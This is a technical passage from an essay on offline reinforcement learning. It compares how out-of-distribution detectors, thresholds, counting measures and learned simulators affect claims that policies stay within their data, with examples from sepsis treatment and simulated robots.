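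The proportions also don't show how many of the "beneficial" actions would have helped. The paper reports that these actions have higher Q-values than the detrimental ones, but training pushed the two groups apart, so the gap is not independent evidence that the beneficial actions would have helped.

Better evidence comes from comparing DOSER with a version that penalises all OOD actions alike instead of sorting them. Sorting raises the average score from 91.6 to 93.2 over nine datasets from three simulated robots. The largest gain is 4.2 points, on HalfCheetah medium-replay, and on three datasets the gain is 0.3 points or less. On these tasks, sorting is only slightly better than a uniform penalty.

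### Inside the convex hull and around it

Yao and colleagues argue that a Q-function can safely generalise within the convex hull of a dataset and a neighbourhood of radius $r$ around it. The convex hull contains every weighted average of the recorded state-action pairs. For two pairs it is the line segment between them, and for many it is the solid shape they span.

The hull may include regions with no data, such as the untried combination of half the largest fluid dose and half the largest vasopressor dose in the earlier example. Including this combination within a guardian's fitted boundary is an error, but Yao and colleagues treat it as part of a region where a Q-function can generalise.

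Their case depends on smoothness. For a pair $x$ whose nearest recorded pair $x_{\mathcal{D}}$ is at distance $d$, they show that

$$\left|Q_\theta(x) - Q_\theta(x_{\mathcal{D}})\right| \le C\left(\sqrt{\min(\lVert x\rVert, \lVert x_{\mathcal{D}}\rVert)}\,\sqrt{d} + 2d\right),$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the learned network and $C$ a constant. The bound assumes a network with two layers, infinite width and an infinitesimally small learning rate. At short distances it shrinks only with the square root of $d$, so making it ten times tighter takes a recorded pair about a hundred times closer.

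The same inequality holds outside the neighbourhood, so reliability does not drop suddenly at the boundary. The only difference is that $d$ no longer has an upper limit.

The bound also limits only how much the network's estimates differ from one another. To relate those estimates to the true values, Yao and colleagues need two more assumptions. The first is that the estimates for recorded pairs are nearly accurate, and their theorem for this requires a policy close to the behaviour policy. The second is that the true value changes little between an OOD action and a nearby recorded action. They derive this from a proposition about the learned network, but a smooth network can approximate a true function that jumps. If a drug becomes toxic above a certain dose, two almost equal doses can have very different true values, whatever the network's properties.

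The SQOG algorithm adds random noise to recorded actions and trains the Q-value of each noisy action towards that of the original. The states all come from the dataset, so SQOG too mainly addresses out-of-distribution actions.

The best evidence for allowing some departures comes from a test in which the true values are known. Yao and colleagues recorded a million samples from a policy that balances a double pendulum and selected the two most frequent states. They then ran the policy from each possible action to measure its true value. In both states, the best action lay in a range that the data hardly covered. SQOG estimated the values there fairly accurately, while TD3+BC, a method that ties the policy closely to the recorded actions, did not. Restricting a policy to familiar actions can therefore prevent it from finding the best one. However, the pendulum has only one action variable,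 and the test covers two very common states. SQOG also does better on 12 robot datasets, where it averages 70.7 against 58.2 for TD3+BC.

### Closeness to an expert

None of these results shows how well a policy acts once it is in an OOD state. Nguyen and Yoo (2025), in *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, propose a measure for this, which they call OOD-MSE. They train a policy on medium or medium-replay data and then apply it to the states in the expert dataset. OOD-MSE is the mean squared difference between its actions and the expert's. They compare their method with the earlier one that it builds on, Diffusion Q-Learning (DQL):

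| HalfCheetah training data | OOD-MSE, One-Step Flow | OOD-MSE, DQL | Score, One-Step Flow | Score, DQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.458 | 0.462 | 63.8 | 51.1 |
| Medium-replay | 0.560 | 0.582 | 51.2 | 47.8 |

Nguyen and Yoo conclude that their method generalises better to OOD states, but the differences in OOD-MSE are about 1% and 4%, and they report no spread over training seeds for this comparison. Both policies are also far from the expert. If the measure averages over the robot's motors, an OOD-MSE of 0.458 means a typical error of 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1. OOD-MSE also does not track the score, since the larger gain in score goes with the smaller gain in OOD-MSE.

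OOD-MSE measures how close a policy's actions are to the expert's on expert states. It involves no rollouts, so it doesn't measure how often a policy leaves its data. It also treats every expert state as OOD without checking with a detector, although some may resemble states in the medium data. A policy that runs well with a different gait would score poorly.

Nguyen and Yoo also argue that a higher score by itself suggests better handling of out-of-distribution states, because rollouts often drift away from the data. But a policy can also score higher by drifting less. Telling these explanations apart would require counting departures from the data.

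### Why the models' approval may be wrong

Those who want to keep policies inside their data reply that the estimate of a departure's benefit comes from a model, and models are least reliable where they have the least data.

*Beyond Penalization* provides some of the evidence for this. DOSER's scores fell when it used dynamics models saved after 10,000 or 20,000 training steps instead of the full 100,000. On medium-replay data, sorting OOD actions with a poorly trained model could work worse than penalising them all alike. The paper's performance guarantee assumes that the model's error stays below the same limit for every state and action, which the critics doubt.

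The paper also tests a safeguard in which five dynamics models predict each next state, and DOSER treats an action as detrimental if their predictions differ too much. This filtered out fewer than 5% of actions and brought no noticeable improvement. The paper takes this as a sign that the model generalises well to moderately unfamiliar actions, though it adds that five models may be too few. Models trained on the same records can also make the same errors, which this check would miss.

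How much a given error rate matters depends on how good the recorded behaviour was. Suppose that 10 of 100 OOD actions are better than the best familiar one, and that the model classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It then approves 8 of the better actions and 18 of the 90 others, so 69% of the actions it calls beneficial are harmful or useless. If 50 of the 100 are better, that share falls to 20%. Data from a half-trained robot leave plenty of room for improvement, but data from experienced clinicians probably leave less, so a medical model would have to be more accurate to be equally useful.

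DOSER's familiarity test also covers only one step, so it would pass State B in the earlier example, which is familiar but has no continuation inside the data.

The reply is weaker against a policy that only changes how often it visits familiar states, because the models have data on those states. When a policy does leave the data, researchers can partly check the model without treating anyone. They can leave one kind of treatment out of the training data, have the model classify it, and compare the result with the outcomes of patients who received it. They would have to account for differences between those patients and the rest, and the check can't cover a treatment that no clinician has ever tried.

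## How to decide that a state lies outside the data

A detector gives each state $x$ a score $z(x)$ that is higher for less familiar states. Detectors make different assumptions about the data, so two of them can produce very different OOD state rates for the same policy.

### Distance and density

The simplest detector fits a single Gaussian distribution to the recorded states and measures how far a state lies from its centre:

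$$z(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the records and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. The square root of $z$ is the Mahalanobis distance. Because $\Sigma$ adjusts for units, the distance is the same whether a hospital measures fluid in millilitres or litres. But the detector assumes the data form one roughly elliptical cloud.

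A nearest-neighbour detector drops that assumption. Its score is the distance to the $k$-th closest record, $x_{(k)}$:

$$z(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert.$$

This distance depends on the units of each variable. In raw units, a trivial difference of 10 millilitres of fluid counts as much as a dangerous drop of 10 percentage points in oxygen saturation. Researchers usually divide each variable by its standard deviation first, which gives every variable equal weight, whether or not it matters for treatment.

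The guardian in the sepsis study uses a kernel density estimate. With $n$ records, $d$ variables and one bump $K$ of width $h$ per record, the estimate and the score are

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right), \qquad z(x) = -\log \hat p(x).$$

Scale matters here too, because one width has to suit all the variables. Even with sensible units, the ranking of states depends on how the researcher expresses a variable. Suppose the density of fluid volumes is 0.001 per millilitre at 100 ml and 0.0001 at 4,000 ml. A patient with 100 ml then looks ten times as familiar as one with 4,000 ml. Using the natural logarithm of the volume instead multiplies each density by the volume, giving 0.1 and 0.4, so the patient with 4,000 ml now looks four times as familiar.

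Distances become less informative as the number of variables grows. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) continues the earlier work on heart pumps with records that have 73 variables: six successive readings of 12 measurements, plus the pump level. If all 73 were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, two random records would typically be about 12.1 apart, and this distance would vary by about 1 from pair to pair. Moving one variable of a state by five standard deviations would raise its typical distance to a record only to about 13.1, which is within the normal variation. With only two variables, the same change would raise the distance from 2 to 5.4. Successive readings of one patient are closely related, so the real data behave as if they had fewer variables, but an extreme value in one measurement is still easier to miss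 than it would be in data with only a few variables.

Density can also be high where there are no records. In the same 73-variable example, density is highest for a patient whose readings are all average, so no density threshold could label that patient OOD. But a typical record lies at a distance of about 8.5 from the average, and only about one in 10,000 lies within 6. This may partly explain why, as *Beyond Penalization* describes, some neural density models often assign higher likelihoods to OOD inputs than to data like those they trained on.

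### Learned models as detectors

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a state with an encoder $f$ and restores it with a decoder $g$. Its reconstruction error serves as the score:

$$z(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2.$$

Using reconstruction error to detect states outside the data assumes that a network trained on familiar states reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, but a flexible network sometimes reconstructs both well. Because the error is a sum over variables, those with larger numerical scales dominate it, and an unusual value in one of many variables may hardly change the total.

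A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single compressed code with a probability distribution $q(c \mid x)$ over codes $c$. This gives a lower bound on the log-density:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(c \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid c)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

The first term rewards good reconstruction, and the second penalises codes that are unusual under the prior $p(c)$. A low value can mean that the state is unfamiliar, or merely that the bound is loose there.

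DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization*, uses a diffusion model. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$ to a state, lets the trained network $D_\theta$ remove the noise, and measures what went wrong:

$$z(x) = \lVert x - D_\theta(x + \sigma\epsilon, \sigma)\rVert.$$

A normalising flow computes a density exactly. It learns a reversible function $f_\theta$ that turns the data into a standard Gaussian, and corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes space at each point:

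$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z\big(f_\theta(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

A neural ODE is a flow that transforms a Gaussian into the data distribution continuously instead of through a stack of layers. A smooth reversible function cannot split a Gaussian into separate pieces, so if the data form several clusters, a flow tends to leave thin bridges of density between them. It can also assign high density to a patient who is average on every measurement, even if the data contain almost no such patients.

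Finally, several models can learn to predict the next state from different random samples of the data. Their disagreement is the score:

$$z(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat s'_m - \bar s' \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s'_m$ is the prediction of model $m$ and $\bar s'$ the average prediction. The assumption is that models agree only where they have data. They may also agree because they extrapolate in the same way, and they may disagree in a familiar state where patients simply respond in many different ways. This detector scores a state together with an action, so it needs a rule for choosing the action before it can label a state.

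### Thresholds and the held-out baseline

Researchers usually set the threshold to exclude a chosen share of the data. If 5% of the recorded states score above it, about 5% of new states from the same hospital will too, even though they come from the same distribution. A policy with an OOD state rate of 5% therefore shows no sign of leaving the data, and a rate of 7% is two percentage points above the baseline.

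The baseline has to come from records that the detector did not train on. A kernel density estimate, for example, adds up bumps of density centered on the training records, so a training record's score includes its own bump. Suppose the 15 coordinates in the sepsis study were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the bumps had a width of 0.5. At a typical one of the 227,000 training records, the record's own bump would then contribute about 300 times the density expected from all the others combined. A threshold that excluded 5% of the training records would label almost every new patient OOD, because new patients have no bump of their own. With two variables instead of 15, a record's own bump would contribute less than 0.01% as much as the others, and the problem would disappear.

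The held-out records should also come from different patients. If the researcher trains the detector on some windows of a stay and tests it on the others, each test window has close neighbours from the same patient in the training set. The baseline is then too low, so a policy that treats new patients seems to leave the data.

The baseline has its own sampling error. With 1,000 held-out stays of 20 windows and a rate of 5%, the 95% margin would be about 0.3 points if all windows were independent. If each stay were either entirely inside or entirely outside the data, the margin would be 1.4 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, so an excess of one point over the baseline may be only sampling error.

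The gap between the policy's rate and the baseline is only a lower bound on how much the policy's state distribution differs from the clinicians'. A policy might match a 5% baseline while avoiding all of the clinicians' rare states and spending 5% of its steps in states that no clinician ever brought about.

### Two clusters and the state between them

Detectors can disagree even after calibration. Suppose a state has one variable and the records form two equal clusters, one around 0 and one around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A policy spends a third of its steps at 5 and the rest at the cluster centres.

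A single Gaussian has its mean at 5, so its density is highest there. To exclude 5% of the data, its threshold cuts off states below −1.64 and above 11.64. A kernel density estimate with bumps of width 0.5 excludes 5% by cutting off states more than 1.96 from the nearest cluster centre. Its density at 5 is about 1/2,400 of the threshold, so it labels that state OOD. Both detectors label 5% of held-out records OOD, but the policy's OOD state rate is 0% with the Gaussian and 33% with the kernel estimate.

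The setting of a detector can matter as much as its type:

| Detector | State 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | typical | 5 is the mean of the data |
| Kernel density, width 0.5 | OOD | hardly any bump reaches 5 |
| Kernel density, width 5 | typical | bumps from both clusters add up, so density is higher at 5 than at 0 or 10 |
| Nearest neighbour, 1,000 records | OOD | the closest record is almost 2 away, while most fresh records have one within 0.1 |
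| Ideal diffusion model, noise 1 | OOD | average error of about 2.3, against 0.6 for recorded states |
| Ideal diffusion model, noise 20 | typical | average error of about 1, against nearly 5 for recorded states |
| Disagreement among models | either | models that fit a straight line through both clusters agree at 5, and more flexible ones may not |

The result for strong noise occurs because the noise removes almost all information about a state, so the best guess is the average of the data, which happens to be 5. DOSER draws its noise levels at random, and *Beyond Penalization* argues that using several levels makes the score more robust.

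Each of these answers can be reasonable, depending on what the data represent. If the variable is a drug dose whose effect changes gradually, a model can probably predict the effect at 5 from the effects at 0 and 10. But if the two clusters are patients with different illnesses, a patient at 5 may have neither. Choosing a detector involves judging which gaps in the data matter, so a researcher who reports a rate should also report the detector, its settings, the threshold and the held-out baseline.

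### Why overlap in a t-SNE plot is not a rate

Researchers often show departures in a picture instead. The usual tool is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which draws points with many variables on a flat page. For each pair of points it computes how likely point $i$ would be to pick point $j$ as its neighbour:

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

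It then moves the points on the page until the distances there give similar probabilities. It preserves fairly well which points are close neighbours.

The method does not preserve density. It adjusts $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which makes $\sigma_i$ large in sparse regions. Sparse, unusual states can therefore look as compact as the densest part of the data. Distances between separate groups also mean little, and they can change with the random start and the chosen number of neighbours.

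Another reason overlap is weak evidence is that the method heavily penalizes drawing close neighbours far apart but only lightly penalizes drawing distant points close together. When it reduces 73 variables to two dimensions, some states that are far from every record may well appear among the records.

Even a perfect map would not give the rate of OOD states, because it has no threshold for counting a state as OOD. Suppose that 500 of 5,000 plotted states are OOD, a rate of 10%. If they resemble one another, they form a visible cluster, but if each is unusual in a different way, they may be scattered around the edge of the data, and the two sets will seem to overlap almost completely.

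Tumay and colleagues use t-SNE plots to compare the training data with policy rollouts. They read one plot as showing that their best policy for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, stays near the data without overlapping them. But t-SNE doesn't preserve the distance between groups, so nearness in the plot means little. A held-out baseline and a count of rollout states outside the data would have shown directly whether the policy leaves the data.

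### Tests with injected faults

To test a detector, researchers need states that they already know lie inside or outside the data. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) created such states in *OOD-RL-Bench* by adding faults to runs of LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing environment with eight state variables and four engine commands. They trained a policy to land the spacecraft and fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs. They then recorded 20 runs of up to 500 steps for each of nine faults, with the fault starting at step 166. They added the sensor faults to recordings afterwards, but introduced the engine and physics faults during the run so that these could affect where the spacecraft went.

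Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random step with the fault scores higher than a random step without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column below shows how many normal steps a detector would wrongly flag with its threshold set to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
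| Sensors dropping out | window statistics | 0.998 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled in time | window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift of all readings | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Engine command stuck | kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% |
| Movements scaled up | prediction error | 0.927 | 17.0% |
| Movements gradually scaled up | prediction error | 0.869 | 48.7% |
| Readings delayed | prediction error | 0.697 | 84.6% |
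| Movements scaled up for one command only | prediction error | 0.636 | 87.6% |

"Window statistics" are averages, slopes and similar summaries of the last few steps. "Prediction error" compares the actual next state with the closest of many predictions from an ensemble of models. Prediction error had the best average over all nine faults, 0.874, compared with 0.730 for kernel density, 0.720 for disagreement among models, 0.705 for an autoencoder and 0.649 for a single Gaussian. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), an older test, found that ensembles did best, but it compared only three methods, all of which measure a model's uncertainty.

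Most of these faults differ from what happens when an offline policy leaves its data. A delayed reading is a state that the spacecraft was in a moment earlier, so a state detector is correct to accept it. The stuck engine command is the closest match, because the physics stay the same and unusual actions take the spacecraft to places where the trained policy would not go. On this fault, kernel density reached 0.919 and the single Gaussian 0.889. These figures may understate how well the detectors work, since the benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as abnormal, even if the spacecraft is still in a familiar state.

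An AUROC of 0.919 sounds good, but the false alarms would ruin a count. If a detector catches a share $t$ of OOD states and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, a policy with a true rate $r$ gets a measured rate of

$$t\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

If a detector flags 95% of out-of-distribution (OOD) states ($t = 0.95$) and 50.9% of in-distribution states ($f = 0.509$), true OOD rates of 10% and 20% produce measured rates of 55.3% and 59.7%, so doubling the true rate raises the measured rate by only 4.4 points. A researcher can estimate $f$ from the held-out baseline and subtract its effect, but estimating $t$ requires examples of real OOD states, which the medical records by definition do not contain. One substitute is to remove a whole group of patients from the training data and see how many of them the detector flags.

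A stricter threshold can instead miss states that lie outside the data. Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold for prediction error at the highest score in held-out normal data. When they scaled up the spacecraft's movements, the first alarm came on average 297 steps after the fault began, out of 334 remaining steps. When they scaled up movements for one command only, the detector never raised an alarm. Prediction error was the best detector for both faults, but with that threshold it would have given an OOD state rate near zero.

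The benchmark also shows that each step should be compared with baseline data from the same point in a run. Mittag and colleagues tested whether scores were higher after step 166 than before it in runs without any fault. A detector based on how quickly nearby paths separate had an AUROC of 0.812, so it tended to give later steps higher scores. Kernel density had an AUROC of 0.376, so it tended to rate later steps as more familiar. If a policy keeps patients in hospital longer than the clinicians did, comparing all its windows with all of theirs confuses departures from the data with the effects of elapsed time.

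All of these results come from one environment and one trained policy. The benchmark has only eight variables, so it cannot test how well the detectors work with dozens.

### Tests with shifted copies

Tumay and colleagues tested five detectors on larger states: a kernel density estimate, a VAE, a normalising flow called RealNVP, a neural ODE and a diffusion model. They also used all five to train policies. The test data came from the heart-pump records and from three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with 14 or 23 variables. They thinned out part of each robot dataset. For each test, they selected five recorded trajectories and made a copy, adding random noise with mean $\mu$ to every variable so that the whole copy was shifted. The detector had to tell the copy from the original.

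The neural ODE did best on the heart-pump records, though the others did nearly as well. The VAE was the most reliable on HalfCheetah and RealNVP on Hopper and Walker2d. The researchers suggest that patients' states are easy to classify because physiology confines them to a small part of the space. The design of the test could also explain it, because a shift of $\mu$ in each of $d$ variables moves a state by $\mu\sqrt d$. If the variables have similar scales, a shift of 0.5 moves a patient's state by 4.3 but a Hopper state by only 1.9. A policy that leaves its data probably changes a few variables at a time, which is harder to detect than a shift in all 73.

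The test also shows that a detector can have a good score but a bad threshold. All five detectors used a threshold meant to exclude 1% of held-out data. On the robot data, kernel density ranked states well, but its labels were hardly better than chance. The neural ODE's threshold flagged nearly all the shifted states, but also about half of the original ones. A policy with an OOD state rate of 50% under that detector may therefore not have left the data at all. This may be because the five trajectories differ from the data used to set the threshold, or because the density changes too sharply between similar states. Either way, the nominal 1% was useless as a baseline, and a researcher would have to measure the actual rate.

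If a 1% threshold works as intended, it wrongly flags 1% of the original states. These make up half the test, so the errors lower accuracy by only half a percentage point. Tumay and colleagues use the threshold to explain why RealNVP's accuracy on the heart-pump records stays flat while its ranking improves. That explanation works only if the accuracy levelled off close to 99.5%.

Diffusion ranked worst on the robot data, but *Beyond Penalization* found it the best of four detectors. That paper used a task with one position variable and one step size, and compared diffusion with an ensemble, a VAE and dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network. The ensemble often labelled OOD pairs as familiar. The two papers compute different diffusion scores: Tumay and colleagues approximate the likelihood by adding up terms from 20 to 50 noise levels, while DOSER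 measures the reconstruction error directly. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may hide differences that reconstruction error would reveal. A description of a diffusion detector therefore needs to include the score it uses. Both comparisons also come from researchers presenting their own methods.

### Environments with a known boundary

A third kind of test would use an environment in which the edge of the training region is known exactly. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, provide such environments, though they use them to score policies and not detectors. During training, every state variable stays between 0 and 1, so the training region is a cube with $N_s$ dimensions. A state's distance outside is

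$$E(s) = 2\max_i \left|s_i - 0.5\right| - 1,$$

which is zero or less inside the cube and 0.2 for a state on the surface of a cube 20% wider. The environments also come with a known optimal policy, so researchers can measure exactly how much worse a learned policy acts as $E$ grows. Over all their experiments, performance fell by 1.4% on average just outside the cube, where $E$ is at most 0.2, and by 5.1% where it is between 0.8 and 1.

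The same test could be used on a detector, since the right label for each state is known. If the states were spread evenly over the cube, the test would show that kernel density estimates are too low near the corners. At a corner of an eight-dimensional cube, only 1/256 of the space around a state lies inside the cube, so the estimated density is about 1/256 of the estimate at the centre, although corner states are just as common. A threshold low enough to accept the corners would also accept many states outside the cube's faces.

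However, an offline dataset may not cover the whole cube. Pleiss and colleagues include an offline version with 50,000 recorded transitions in eight dimensions. Dividing each side of the cube into four gives 65,536 cells, and about 47% of them would be empty if the recorded states were spread evenly and independently. A state in an empty cell is inside the training region but may well be missing from the data. The environments also fold every movement back into the cube, so a policy can never leave it during a rollout, and the researchers have to place the policy outside by hand. The environments are therefore suitable for checking a detector's labels but not for counting how often a policy drifts away from the training region.

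### When the policy has trained against the detector

Even a well-tested detector gives a biased comparison if one of the policies was trained with that detector as its guardian. The training teaches the policy to avoid states the guardian flags, but not OOD states it misses, and the policy will move towards those if their predicted reward is high.

Suppose a guardian misses 10% of the OOD states that an ordinary policy visits and raises no false alarms. If an unguarded policy spends 20% of its steps in OOD states, the measured rate is 18%. If a guarded policy spends 10% of its steps in OOD states, all of which the guardian misses, the measured rate is 0%. The guarded policy's advantage then looks like 18 points when it is actually 10. In the two-cluster example, a policy trained with the single Gaussian could spend every step at 5 and still have a measured rate of zero.

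A penalty of zero can also mean that the detector isn't working. In training on the heart-pump records, the penalties from the VAE and the diffusion model were zero. Tumay and colleagues conclude that these detectors failed to penalise the policy enough, but they could not have distinguished this from a policy that stayed within its data by looking at the penalty alone.

The same caution applies to DOSER, whose share of in-distribution actions rises during training. DOSER uses the same detector to measure this share and to choose which actions to penalise in training, so the measured share would probably rise even if the detector missed many OOD actions. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also builds detection into training. It uses a VAE to generate state-action pairs and a classifier to pick out those that are unsafe or OOD, then lowers their estimated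 rewards and raises their estimated safety costs. Using this classifier to compare policies would favour the one trained with it.

The remedy is to score every policy with a detector that was not used to train any of them. If this second detector also misses 10% of OOD states, but different ones, it measures about 18% for the unguarded policy and 9% for the guarded one, which is close to the true ratio. To make its mistakes different, the researcher should choose another type of detector, for instance nearest-neighbour distance if the guardian uses a single Gaussian, and fit it to different patients. If both detectors were kernel density estimates with the same width, using different patients would correct errors caused by the particular sample but not those caused by the width. The researcher also must not use the new detector to choose settings or decide which trained policy to keep, because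 picking the policy with the lowest measured rate favours policies that enter OOD states the detector misses.

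## What to count and where to run the policy

A detector labels single steps, so a researcher still has to decide how to count the departures and where to run the policy. Either choice can reverse the ranking of two policies, even with the same detector and threshold.

### Five ways to count departures

The OOD state rate describes how much of its time a policy spends in OOD states, but not how many patients this affects. Suppose a policy treats 1,000 simulated patients for 20 windows each, and 200 of the 20,000 windows are departures. The rate is 1%, but the departures could be spread in very different ways:

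| How the departures fall | Patients with any departure | Average windows outside per departing patient |
|---|---|---|
| All windows of a few patients | 1% | 20 |
| Independently, at each window | 18% | 1.1 |
| One window each | 20% | 1 |

For a rate $p$ and rollouts of $H$ steps, the share of rollouts with any departure, $q$, can lie anywhere in the range

$$p \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min(1, Hp),$$

and equals $1-(1-p)^H$ if the steps are independent. A patient's condition changes slowly, so departures probably cluster, and $q$ is then lower than independence would give.

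The share of rollouts with at least one flagged window needs its own held-out baseline. If a detector's threshold is set to flag 5% of recorded windows, and false alarms are independent, 64% of new patients from the same hospital will have at least one false alarm over 20 windows. To lower that to 5% of patients, the threshold would have to flag only about 0.26% of windows.

Three more counts describe when a policy leaves its data, how far it goes and whether it comes back:

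| Count | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Share of steps | How much of the policy's time is in OOD states? |
| Share of rollouts with any departure | How many patients are ever in an OOD state? |
| Time to first departure | How long can the policy run before someone should check it? |
| Distance from the data | How far beyond the records does it go? |
| Time taken to return | Once outside, how long does it stay there? |

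The average time to first departure is misleading if it covers only the rollouts that depart. If one policy leaves its data in 1 of 100 rollouts, at step 2, and another in 90 of 100, at step 15, the second has the longer average. A better summary is the share of rollouts that are still inside after $t$ steps:

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{n_k}\right).$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of rollouts that reach step $k$ without an earlier departure, and $d_k$ is the number of those that depart at that step. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for survival times. It uses rollouts that end early, but assumes they would have been as likely to depart later as the rollouts that continue. Patients who go home early because they are well probably don't fit that assumption.

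Early endings distort the share of steps more seriously, because a policy can have a lower departure rate when the patient dies sooner. Suppose a patient enters an OOD state at window 10 under each of two policies and stays outside the data from then on. If the patient dies at window 11 under the first policy, 2 of 11 windows are departures, or 18%. If the patient survives until window 20 under the second, 11 of 20 are, or 55%.

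Distance matters because a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a state just past the threshold from one far beyond every record, and Pleiss and colleagues found that policies did worse the farther out they started. A percentile among held-out records is easy to interpret but can't exceed 100, so researchers also have to report the raw score for extreme states. As with the time to first departure, the time taken to return is sometimes unknown, in this case because the rollout ends while the policy is still outside the training data.

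### Places to run the policy

| Place | Source of the next state | Main problem for counting |
|---|---|---|
| Real environment | reality | too dangerous for patients |
| Hand-built simulator | equations written by people | available for robots, hardly for patients |
| Learned simulator | a model fitted to the records | least reliable outside the records |
| None (reweighting) | the recorded trajectories | no records of the states that matter most |

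Hospitals sometimes test a learned policy by letting it recommend treatments while clinicians continue to decide. This shows whether the recommended doses are unusual, but not which states the policy would have led to, because the patients receive the treatment the clinicians choose.

A hand-built simulator such as HalfCheetah computes each movement from equations of physics, which apply equally to postures missing from the dataset. A count of how often a policy leaves the data in such a simulator is therefore as accurate as the detector and the equations. No comparable equations exist for a patient with sepsis.

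ICU-Sepsis, a public simulator built from MIMIC-III, uses a table of transition probabilities instead of equations. The table has 716 states, three of which mark the end of a stay, and 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses a simplified version of the simulator to generate artificial records, and describes the result as semi-synthetic evaluation, not a test of treatment effectiveness.

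For counting departures, such a table has one great advantage. A researcher can generate a small training dataset $\mathcal{D}$ from it and then know exactly which states are missing. Let $p_t(s)$ be the probability that a policy in state $s$ enters a missing state within the next $t$ steps, with $p_0(s) = 0$. Then

$$p_t(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[\mathbf{1}(s' \notin \mathcal{D}) + \mathbf{1}(s' \in \mathcal{D})\,p_{t-1}(s')\right].$$

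Applying this 20 times gives the exact share of rollouts with at least one departure, without using a detector or running any rollouts. But all 716 states in the table summarise real records, so a simulated patient always matches one of those states. The result measures how often a policy leaves the artificial dataset, but it can't show how often the policy would leave the hospital's dataset.

### The nearest-neighbour simulator in the sepsis study

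Yan and colleagues ran their policies in a learned $k$-nearest-neighbour simulator. Given a patient's state and the policy's doses, it finds similar past cases and predicts "the most likely next state" from them. Each evaluation starts from the real state of a test patient, and the simulated stays last 20 windows.

Whether such a simulator can show a departure at all depends on how it turns the past cases into a next state. The paper doesn't specify this, and it gives neither $k$ nor the measure of similarity. Suppose no recorded patient ever received more than 15 litres of fluid in total, and a policy gives 2 litres in every window. A real patient would pass 15 litres at window 8 and reach 40 litres at window 20. The simulator's answer depends on its rule:

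| Rule for the next state | Total after 20 windows | Windows beyond the recorded range |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the next state of the closest case | at most 15 litres | 0% |
| Average the next states of several close cases | at most 15 litres | 0% |
| Add the average change in those cases to the current state | 40 litres, if they also received 2 litres | 65% |

The first two rules pull a rollout back towards the data at every step. Copying also makes a kernel density detector fitted to the same records ineffective, because the estimated density has a bump at every copied state. Averaging can also move a rollout away from the data. If two of five similar patients are on a ventilator, the average patient is 40% ventilated, a state that no record contains. The simulator, not the policy, has then caused the departure.

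Two results suggest that the simulator doesn't keep every rollout within the data. In the t-SNE plots, the unguarded policies reach many states that lie apart from the records. The paper also gives no mortality estimates for MB-TRPO and MB-CPO, the two unguarded policies trained in the simulator, because their rollouts were unstable. But the plots can't rule out that the separate states are copies of recorded ones. If a policy visits the same few recorded states thousands of times, the copies are each other's closest neighbours, and t-SNE may draw them as a separate cluster. So the simulator may hide departures from the data, but the published description doesn't establish that it does.

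Either the code or a simple check of the simulated stays would show whether the simulator moves patients back. A patient's total fluid input must rise by at least the dose just given, so any smaller rise in the predicted total means the simulator has moved the patient back.

A second problem, under any of these rules, is that a nearest-neighbour model always returns a prediction, however distant its neighbours are. Under MB-CPO, the fluid dose changed by 49,200 on average from one window to the next, compared with 648 under clinicians. If these are millilitres, the policy was raising or lowering the dose by an average of about 49 litres every four hours. The nearest neighbours for such a dose are probably the patients who received the most fluid, whatever their condition. The simulator then predicts the course of a different kind of patient. Reporting the distance to the neighbours at each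 step would at least show where the predictions stop being informative.

Yan and colleagues also use this kind of simulator both to train the model-based policies and to evaluate all the policies. A model-based policy that has learned to exploit the simulator's errors will benefit from them again in evaluation, while CQL and its variants train directly on the records and so could not learn to exploit them. Yan and colleagues describe fitting the simulator to the training patients in one passage and to the complete dataset in another. If the evaluation simulator includes the test patients, the closest case to a test patient's starting state is that same patient, and a policy that gives the clinician's dose may replay the recorded stay. An evaluation simulator of a different type, fitted to patients not used in training, would avoid both problems.

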